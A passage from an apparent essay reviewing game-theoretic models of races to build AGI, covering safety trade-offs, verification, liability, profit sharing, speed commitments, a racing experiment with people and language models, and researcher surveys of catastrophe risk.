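Suppose A is 3, B is 1 and x is 30 per cent. The advantage is worth 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. If death is worth 0, 5 percentage points of added risk lower each side's expected payoff by about 0.1, since their average prospects are worth 2. That loss is smaller than the advantage, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. The added risk would have to reach 20 points for it to become a stag hunt.

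Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the countries can then cooperate by threatening that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. A country that accelerates first gains an advantage for only one round but faces the extra danger until the end. If profits made along the way are ignored, the threat works when c is greater than the value of the advantage multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in that round. In the example, that chance must be below 25 per cent.

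A round lasts as long as the other side takes to notice and respond. Cooperation can survive a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in that time, but not a 40 per cent chance. This helps to explain why Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the August 2026 post quotes, expects any treaty to be unstable. He thinks either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence too quickly for the other to catch up.

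Repeating the game doesn't always help the two sides cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which they end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make his game less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear only once he adds the danger AI poses to both countries.

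### Who is ahead, and by how much

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other. As in the RAND model, a state that pauses takes full precautions and may still win, while a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome also depends on the gap in capability, how much better winning is than losing, how bad losing control would be, and technological uncertainty. Greater uncertainty makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

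They find four possible situations:

- Preemption, in which a race is the only stable outcome
- Trust, which is a stag hunt
- Subversion, in which the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races
- Safe Harmony, in which both pause

They say that a near-tie favours Preemption, because cutting corners is most tempting when a little extra speed could decide the winner. Their formulas show that whether it does also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The table applies those formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the gain from winning instead of losing.

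| Chance that the state ahead wins if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a tie) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 60% | C below 2.1 | 2.1 to 6.9 | Never | Above 6.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

A tie therefore produces Preemption only if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is worse than that, a close race becomes a stag hunt, and trust could lead both sides to pause. When one side is far ahead, trust may not be enough, because the laggard may race even if it is sure that the other side has paused. Cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

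A selfish leader could be in any of the first three possible situations in the tie row, depending on how much they want to win. If L is 1 and D is 0, as in the earlier examples, C is 1 / (W − 1). Two tied leaders who each have a W of 3 have a C of 0.5, so they will race. If W is 1.2, C is 5 and they are in a stag hunt. If W is 1.1, C is 10 and each should pause even if the other races.

More uncertainty makes restraint easier because cutting corners gains less. When the two sides are tied, racing against a side that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If the uncertainty doubles, racing raises it only to 68 per cent. Preemption then requires C to be below 0.8, and both sides pause once C is above 2.2.

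*The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains these results for a general audience. It says current investment and rhetoric suggest the great powers still expect to benefit from racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating each country as a single rational player leaves out competition within it. A president facing an election and a chief executive facing a rival company may each want something other than what is best for the country.

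### Checking that the other side has paused

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be a stag hunt, because nobody wants to pause alone in either game. The difference is what a lab would do if it were sure that all the others had stopped.

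In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to join. He replied, "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Someone in a stag hunt would prefer to pause on those terms, but the answer is weak evidence that Hassabis is in one, because he gave up nothing by saying so. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma also wants rivals to pause, and so has good reason to promise to join them.

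The same problem arose in September 2026, when the heads of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they didn't, their appeal was just a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick. But a lab's refusal to slow down on its own wouldn't prove that, since a sincere leader in a stag hunt would also wait for the others. Carrying on after the others had verifiably stopped would be much stronger evidence of bad faith.

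Verification changes what each side believes about the other but doesn't change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, that can be enough for both sides to pause. Katzke and Futerman point out that the checks needn't be perfect, because each side needs only enough confidence to make pausing worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if detected cheating leads to a punishment, such as a fine or the end of the agreement.

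Katzke and Futerman cite research on why arms control is rare, which found that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. They are optimistic about verifying limits on superintelligence because building it would probably require enormous data centres, which other states can already see by satellite. That advantage would shrink if developers learned to train such systems on less hardware or across many small sites.

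Labs face a commercial version of this problem because an inspector who can see whether a company has slowed down may also see its best ideas. Fortune reported that the labs want neutral checks backed by the government. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators permanent access to each leading lab, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators with that much access could probably detect a secret training run much sooner than satellites could.

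Evaluators inside American labs can't reassure anyone about what Chinese labs are doing. Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Of the three, only the speed limit would directly slow the race. Amodei says that without China's cooperation, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. So even if American labs trusted each other completely, they could resume racing once that lead was gone.

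## When developers choose how fast to go

A lab leader who has decided to build superintelligence must also decide how carefully to build it and when to release it. Rivals affect both choices, because every extra month of testing gives them a month to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety developers would choose to give up for speed under this pressure.

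### Giving up safety for speed

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish.

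The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, the widest possible gap in skill is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's win is. A team gets 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − e from a rival's success. In terms of the leader's four payoffs, e is (W − L) / (W − D), so at an enmity of 1 a rival's win is as bad as death. A leader who wants only a long life has an enmity near 0, and a leader with W = 3, L = 1 and D = 0 has an enmity of two-thirds.

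Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount z, its chance of winning rises by z / µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it z / n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ / (e × n)

If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2.

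| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but it gains just as much from cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. When µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The risk falls because only unskilled teams cut corners in that case, and an unskilled team rarely beats four others.

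More surprisingly, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. When skill is public, the most skilled team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, which is just low enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. A team with a large lead can therefore be careful, but one with a rival right behind it drops most of its precautions. Teams that know no one's skill can't react to a close race, so they choose the same middling level of safety every time.

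Lower enmity reduces the risk in all these cases. If five leaders each had a W of 1.1, their enmity would be 0.09, and the chance of disaster would be 11 per cent instead of 67 per cent, even with all skills public.

### Why the most reckless developer sets the level

In Polborn's model, every developer releases an AI, and any of these AIs could kill everyone. Each developer chooses x, how much its AI may do independently. A catastrophe follows if any developer's x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows. The threshold is the same for everyone, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest x any developer chooses.

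If everyone survives, developer i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (sum of every developer's x^α)

where α measures how decisive a stronger AI is. Against one equally strong rival, a developer that becomes 10 per cent looser raises its chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent if α is 3, and to 95 per cent if α is 30.

Suppose α is 3, your rival has set x at 10, and you have set it at 8. If nobody dies, you have a 34 per cent chance of winning. Loosening to 10 raises that to 50 per cent without adding any danger, because your rival was already at 10. Being more careful than a rival therefore lowers your chance of winning without making anyone safer. The same reasoning applies at any pair of values, so everybody ends up as loose as the loosest developer.

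But a developer that exceeds that level raises the risk for everyone, including itself. The leader who most wants to win has the strongest reason to exceed it, so a level can last only if this leader doesn't want to go higher. The other leaders' preferences don't matter, because they will match whatever level the most reckless one chooses.

Polborn gives a condition for stopping. Let π be the most reckless leader's prize, measured as a multiple of what that leader loses by dying. With D at 0 and L at 1, π is W − 1. With N developers, a level of x can last only if

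(N − 1) / N² × π / (1 + π / N) × α ≤ survival elasticity

The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when developers loosen by 1 per cent. For example, if loosening from 100 to 101 lowers the chance of survival from 60 to 58.8 per cent, the elasticity is 2. The left side measures the temptation to go further, and the right side measures the danger of doing so.

If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, π is 0.1 and W is 1.1. With two developers, the left side is 1/4 × 0.1/1.05 × α, or 0.0238 × α. With five, it is 4/25 × 0.1/1.02 × α, or 0.0157 × α. To turn these into risks, Polborn assumes that the chance of catastrophe, p, rises linearly as developers loosen. The elasticity is then p / (1 − p), and the developers stop loosening where it equals the left side.

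| How decisive a stronger AI is | Chance of catastrophe, two developers | Chance of catastrophe, five developers |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| α = 30 | 42% | 32% |
| α = 300 | 88% | 82% |

A leader with a W of 1.1 and no rivals would accept a risk of at most 9 per cent to win the prize, though in this model it wouldn't need to take any, since a lone developer wins whatever it does. Two rival leaders with the same W and an α of 30 end up taking a 42 per cent risk. Each then has an expected utility of about 0.61, compared with 1.05 if both had stayed completely safe. They reach this level because taking slightly more risk than the other greatly raises a leader's chance of winning, but the other then matches it and cancels the gain.

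These are the safest levels that can last. If one rival drops every restriction, the others gain nothing by keeping theirs, so total recklessness is always an equilibrium too. Polborn expects developers to coordinate on the safest equilibrium and shows that they would if they chose one after another.

### Do more rivals make the race safer?

The last table shows less risk with five developers than with two, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues usually find. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about when a developer's recklessness harms the developer itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts corners makes things worse only if it wins, which becomes less likely as teams join. In Polborn's, a developer that is less cautious than everyone else raises the risk of catastrophe whether it wins or not. That added risk hardly changes with the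 number of rivals, but the benefit of being slightly less cautious shrinks because it is less likely to put a developer ahead of four rivals than ahead of one.

Gan's model of racing labs gives the more familiar result that risk rises with the number of labs. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Gan holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given speed and divides it among the labs, so each lab in a larger industry bears a smaller share of the harm from its own speed. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

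Polborn's reassuring result also depends on two conditions that could easily fail in a real race. First, π must be at most 1, meaning that nobody would risk their life to win at odds worse than a coin toss. With a W of 10 and an α of 3, for example, the risk rises from 55 per cent with two developers to 61 per cent with four. Second, the newcomers must be no more reckless than the developers already there. When three newcomers join two leaders with a W of 1.1, the race becomes more dangerous if even one newcomer has a W above about 1.15. If one has a W of 2, the risk at an α of 3 rises from 6.7 to 29 per cent.

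More labs therefore probably mean more danger. A larger group is more likely to include someone who badly wants to win, and five separate projects to build superintelligence very likely have more ways to go wrong than one.

### Racing for something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race more dangerous, because when the same resources are divided among more firms, more goes into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number, the firms therefore race for an AGI with a negative expected value.

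For example, suppose W is 2, S and L are 1, and D is 0, so the break-even risk for a leader with no rivals is 50 per cent. In a small industry, firms are careful enough that the first AGI carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. Building it first is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, which is better than today. In a crowded industry the risk is 60 per cent and building it first is worth only 0.8, so every leader would prefer that nobody build AGI.

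But if one leader leaves the crowded race, somebody else finishes first with the same 60 per cent risk, so leaving is worth 0.4. Staying in with even a one in ten chance of finishing first is worth 0.44. By the added-risk formula, this leader should leave only if their lab's presence adds more than 4 percentage points to the risk.

The critical number also affects whether labs should have more computing power. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner on average. But in an industry with few firms they can also make it safer, because developers can do more safety work as well as more research, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026). Above the critical number, the effect on safety reverses. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small industry, where limiting the number of competitors might do more good.

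### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a bleaker result. It models two rivals who are close to AGI and must each decide when to deploy it. In the model, the size of a possible catastrophe doesn't affect how long they wait, though most people would expect them to wait longer if the catastrophe would be worse.

Let V be the value of an aligned AGI to its owner, X the loss from a catastrophe, p the chance of one, and I the cost of deploying. Assume that second place is worth nothing. The side that deploys first expects

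(1 − p) × V − p × X − I

and the side that follows expects

−p × X

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so p × X appears in both lines. Subtracting one from the other removes it, and deploying first is better whenever

(1 − p) × V > I

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose V is 100, X is 500, I is 10 and p is 20 per cent. Deploying first has an expected value of 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. Following is even worse, at −100, so each side hurries to be first.

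Deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 137.5, but going first is better than following whenever V is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where each side deploys although it expects to lose by it. If X doubles to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without making either side deploy sooner, and more of the deployments that would have happened anyway have a negative expected value.

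Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't launch can expect to survive. A country then expects to suffer the destruction of a nuclear war only if it strikes first, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

#### What the cancellation requires

X disappears completely only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. In Tan's model, that chance falls as researchers spend longer on safety. If one side waits, the two risks are equal only if the other deploys immediately, with no extra research.

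Suppose the rival needs a few more months, and that research in those months would lower the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. Deploying now then adds 2 percentage points of risk, so the leader must again weigh 2 per cent of X against the gain of 70 from going first. That 2 per cent is 10 if X is 500, much less than the gain, but 100 if X is 5,000, which makes waiting better. So a large enough catastrophe does deter the leader from deploying now, even if the rival is only slightly behind. For a purely selfish leader, though, X is only the loss of their own life, and 2 per cent of that may not outweigh a prize they badly want.

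The cancellation also depends on second place being worth almost nothing. That may be true for a defeated country, but it probably isn't for the head of a losing company. For a leader who wants only a long life, V is close to zero in this comparison, so they have no reason to hurry.

When a leader thinks their own lab is safer than its rival, X returns to the calculation as a reason to deploy. If they put the risk at 18 per cent for their own AI and 20 per cent for the rival's, going first seems to reduce the expected loss by 2 per cent of X, so the more they fear a catastrophe, the sooner they want to deploy. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Both leaders can believe their own lab is the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong.

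Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that falls short of extinction, wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This prediction follows from the cancellation if the disaster taught people only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But the disaster would probably also make them think a catastrophe is more likely, which matters a little. In the example, raising p from 20 to 50 per cent raises the V needed for racing from 12.5 to 20.

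### Why other models find a point at which developers slow down

Tan's race has no threshold like the one that turns the simplest build-or-pause game into a stag hunt. The results are compatible because that threshold depends on what a side should do if its rival pauses, and Tan considers only a rival who builds. Against that rival, building is the better choice in both models. Tan draws the same distinction between his model and RAND's, which covers the choice countries face before a race begins.

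A threshold can also appear in a race already under way if developers can change speed and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what that research can make safe, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The leading firm can therefore reduce the danger to itself and its rival by slowing down.

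In the simplest version of the model, the yearly chance of disaster is the same whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. If a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 8 per cent, and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the model has three ranges.

| Yearly chance of disaster while ahead of safety | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
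|---|---|
| Below 1% | Race |
| 1% to 5% | Race, or keep pace with safety |
| Above 5% | Keep pace with safety |

The lower limit of 1 per cent is the extra yearly growth in profits that both firms get if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety together. Below that limit, racing is better for both. The upper limit of 5 per cent is what a firm gives up each year by slowing down while its rival races on. Above that limit, the firm in front would rather slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between the limits, what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

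In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms seek profits that grow smoothly with each advance, while in Tan's they seek one huge prize that goes to whoever deploys first. The race for AI could change from the first kind of race into the second. While labs sell successive models, a leader who slows down loses some customers but can win them back. Once somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage, a lab that delays even briefly may lose everything. Restraint is therefore easier to start early, when there is still time to benefit from it.

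#### Is it safer to know how close a rival is?

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. They consider firms that keep new models secret until release. A firm can then speed up and build a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the secrecy lasts, the larger the lead. In the middle range of risk, firms cannot sustain a slower pace if the secrecy lasts long enough.

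Information is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only react by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also respond to what their rival does. If each firm will race as soon as it sees the other accelerate, and can see this quickly, neither gains much by accelerating. Real labs can change their plans every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic for most of the race.

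Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides know that neither is close to deploying. Near the end of the race, however, there may be no time left to respond, and a side that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

### Making the developer pay

These models suggest three ways to change the payoffs: penalize the side that deploys an unsafe AI, give the loser part of the prize, or get developers to commit to a slower pace.

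A penalty that falls only on the side that deploys doesn't cancel out when a developer compares going first with following. In the example with V at 100, going first is better by 70 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, so a penalty of more than 350, payable if the AI turns out to be misaligned, would remove the advantage. Because each side would lose X, Tan calculates that the penalty must be twice X to make developers as cautious as the two sides' joint interest requires, whatever the value of V.

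Nobody could collect such a penalty after human extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over the money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. He admits that no company could post twice the cost of global ruin. But he reaches that figure by assuming that the developer loses the money only in a catastrophe. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the money, any amount above 70 is enough in the example.

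In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that liability can work well for smaller disasters. In their model, two firms decide whether to release an AI now or test it privately first. If a released AI proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and can withdraw the product. When the AI is likely enough to be unsafe, neither firm releases early, even though the first to enter would gain a larger market share. At somewhat lower risks, firms may be too slow, because each waits for the other to try the technology on the public.

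They also find that a firm without competitors should not always pay for all the harm it causes. It gets only part of the benefit from its product, so full liability could make it too cautious. The share of the harm it pays for should equal its profit as a share of the total gain to the firm and its customers. If customers gain three times as much as the firm, it should pay for a quarter of the harm. With competitors, the race to be first can still lead to early release even after a regulator has set liability at that level.

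None of this would do much to deter a selfish leader who expects to win a decisive advantage. Losing the deposit wouldn't matter to a leader who died in a catastrophe, and one who survived and won could easily afford it, especially since most of the money would be the investors'. Tan accepts that such a leader might consider it a reasonable price for dominance. A penalty that takes effect before the leader gains that advantage is more promising. The threat of losing the company or going to prison for attempting an uncertified deployment could deter a leader while a government is still strong enough to enforce it.

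Liability would affect the same leader more in the years before superintelligence. Lawsuits over accidents would cost the company money it needed for the race, and some precautions it took to avoid being sued might also be useful for more dangerous systems.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by whoever wins to share the profits. In Tan's model, if the loser receives a fraction f of the prize, deploying first is better only when

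(1 − 2f) × (1 − p) × V > I

In the example, racing stops being worthwhile when the loser's share reaches about 44 per cent. At an equal split, developers have no reason to be first.

A much smaller share might be enough for a leader who mainly wants money, because a second fortune is worth less than the first. Suppose the leader who spends $100 million a year and could spend $100 billion by winning has logarithmic utility. On a scale where $500 a year is worth 0, losing is worth 12.2 and winning 19.1. With a 25 per cent chance of a safe win and 5 percentage points of added risk, this leader should race. If a windfall clause gives the loser a tenth of the $100 billion, losing is worth 16.8 and winning 19.0. The gap has shrunk by two-thirds and the leader has more to lose by dying, so staying out is the better choice.

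The calculation assumes that the loser gets the share without joining the race. If only competitors could claim it, the clause would attract more competitors.

Sharing the money works less well when leaders have other motives. A leader who wants a longer life doesn't need a windfall clause, as long as the winner doesn't withhold the cure. A leader who wants to be first can't share that with a rival, and one who wants to rule would not be satisfied with a tenth of the money. A leader who races out of fear of a rival would value a guarantee of freedom more than a promise of money. Either promise depends on enforcement, and a winner powerful enough to dominate every rival could break it. A windfall clause is therefore most believable when the winner will still be subject to a government, which also makes the winner's power less frightening.

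Gan considers a more drastic form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes its research findings. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research brings the whole industry closer to both profit and danger. The labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, and in Gan's main scenario the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. A leader who wanted to win would be especially unlikely to agree to this. Publication would also work less well in practice, since labs could delay it or keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

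### Committing to go slower

A lab could benefit from committing to a slower and safer approach if this led its rivals to slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond this way when the commitment is convincing, which can leave all the firms better off.

In Polborn's model, a careful developer's commitment achieves nothing, because the danger depends on the systems of its less careful rivals. Only the most reckless developer can make everyone safer by committing, and its leader is the least inclined to do so.

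Gan's model falls in between. Rivals may respond to a small slowdown by slowing down or speeding up, depending on the size of the prize and the number of labs. With N labs, they slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps anyway. This is always true with two labs. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times what each survivor keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. A commitment to slow down is therefore most likely to spread when there are few labs.

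Whether a lab loses by committing to slow down depends on how much it slows. As calculated earlier, almost stopping isn't worthwhile for a leader with a W of 4. But suppose that one of Gan's three labs cuts the share of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable from 50 to 10 per cent. Its rivals slow down slightly, and the chance that everyone survives rises from 25 to 32 per cent. By Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of the prize if everyone survives falls from 33 to about 20 per cent. On these figures, a selfish leader with a W of 4 has an expected utility of about 0.5 with or without the cut, and one with a smaller W would gain by it.

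A safety agreement that doesn't limit speed is weaker. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan tests what might happen if such an agreement led every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5. The labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs made the same safety effort but also kept to a common speed chosen to suit them all, it would be 4 per cent.

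A selfish leader has much more to gain from a speed limit that binds everyone than from any promise made alone. Under the common rule in Gan's main scenario, the three labs still have equal chances of winning, and their leaders have a 94 per cent chance of surviving. A leader with a W of 4 would value that at about 1.9, against 0.5 for the race. Even a leader who cared only about power should want such a rule, unless they were already well ahead or expected to be able to cheat. Cheating would still be tempting, because a lab that secretly sped up while the others obeyed would improve its chance of winning.

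## What experiments and surveys show about accepting the risk

Researchers have tested part of this theory by paying volunteers to play a simplified race, and have surveyed people on how likely they think a real catastrophe is.

### Racing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one race against a stranger, with both playing as companies developing a technology. In every round, the two players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

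The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners could lose everything they had earned in the race, and this was more likely the more often they had played unsafe. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had done so in half the rounds.

The table shows the points a player could expect from a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

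| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| You play unsafe once, your rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| You always play unsafe, your rival never does | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but they lose nearly everything when it is 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, a single unsafe move is very profitable against a rival who always plays safe, because it wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk. Polborn's developers face the same temptation to be slightly less careful than their rivals.

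The volunteers played unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a winner who played unsafe 56 per cent of the time had about a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but detected no difference.

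Theory predicts a much sharper response to risk. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed a model of this game in which profitable strategies spread through a population. At its main settings, the model predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. The volunteers played unsafe less often than the model predicts when the risk was low, and far more often when it was high.

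Players responded more clearly to each other. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also seemed more likely to make unsafe moves, a finding that gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern appears after rounds in which both players were safe, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that neither proves cause and effect.

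Before the race, each volunteer also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. This choice didn't predict how they raced. In several models of the AI race, the leader who most wants to win determines how much danger everyone faces. The experiment suggests that we couldn't identify that leader by measuring willingness to take small gambles, though we can learn little about anyone's desire for power from a choice involving £1.40.

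Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. This fits Roussel and colleagues' prediction that a state far behind may race even if the leading state pauses.

### Language models in the same race

In 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

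| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People's play varied more than the average suggests. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while almost every race by the two Claude models fit one of two patterns. Claude Opus 5 also responded much more strongly to the level of risk than people did. It almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

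The models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time.

A model can also play plausibly without understanding the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Language models are poor stand-ins for lab leaders, both for this reason and because changing a sentence in the prompt could make a simulated chief executive reckless.

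### What small stakes can't reveal

The volunteers could lose a couple of pounds, and they knew they were in no physical danger. Their choices show how people respond to a rival and a modest incentive, but not what they would do if they were risking their own death and everyone else's.

The experiment also differs from a real race in who bears the danger. Only the winner could lose everything, so a player could avoid this risk by coming second. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and one player is unsafe in all nine rounds while the other is unsafe in eight and safe in one. The player who made the safe move loses the race but keeps about 17 points, while the winner can expect only about 12. A lab leader could not avoid the danger by losing, because a rival's misaligned superintelligence would kill the loser too.

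These differences may bias the results in opposite directions. People probably gamble more freely with £2 than with their lives. But playing safe protected the volunteers whatever their rival did, which gave them a reason for caution that a lab leader lacks. The experiment therefore can't show whether lab leaders would take more or fewer risks than the volunteers.

The volunteers' habit of answering unsafe moves with unsafe moves is more likely to carry over to lab leaders, because it doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on this kind of response to keep firms at a safe pace. If leaders behave the same way, one lab's visible recklessness or restraint could spread to others.

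### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Katja Grace has led a large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Over half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as Alexander reported in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to advertise a powerful product can't explain their answers.

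Earlier surveys found similar levels of concern. In 2022, 48 per cent of 738 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It. In 2023, the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

A selfish leader can't put these answers directly into the break-even formula. The formula needs the chance of catastrophe if the leader builds superintelligence, whereas the survey asked about the future of AI in general, including futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, thinks only superintelligence could cause it, and gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The researcher's estimate of the risk if superintelligence does arrive must then be 20 per cent.

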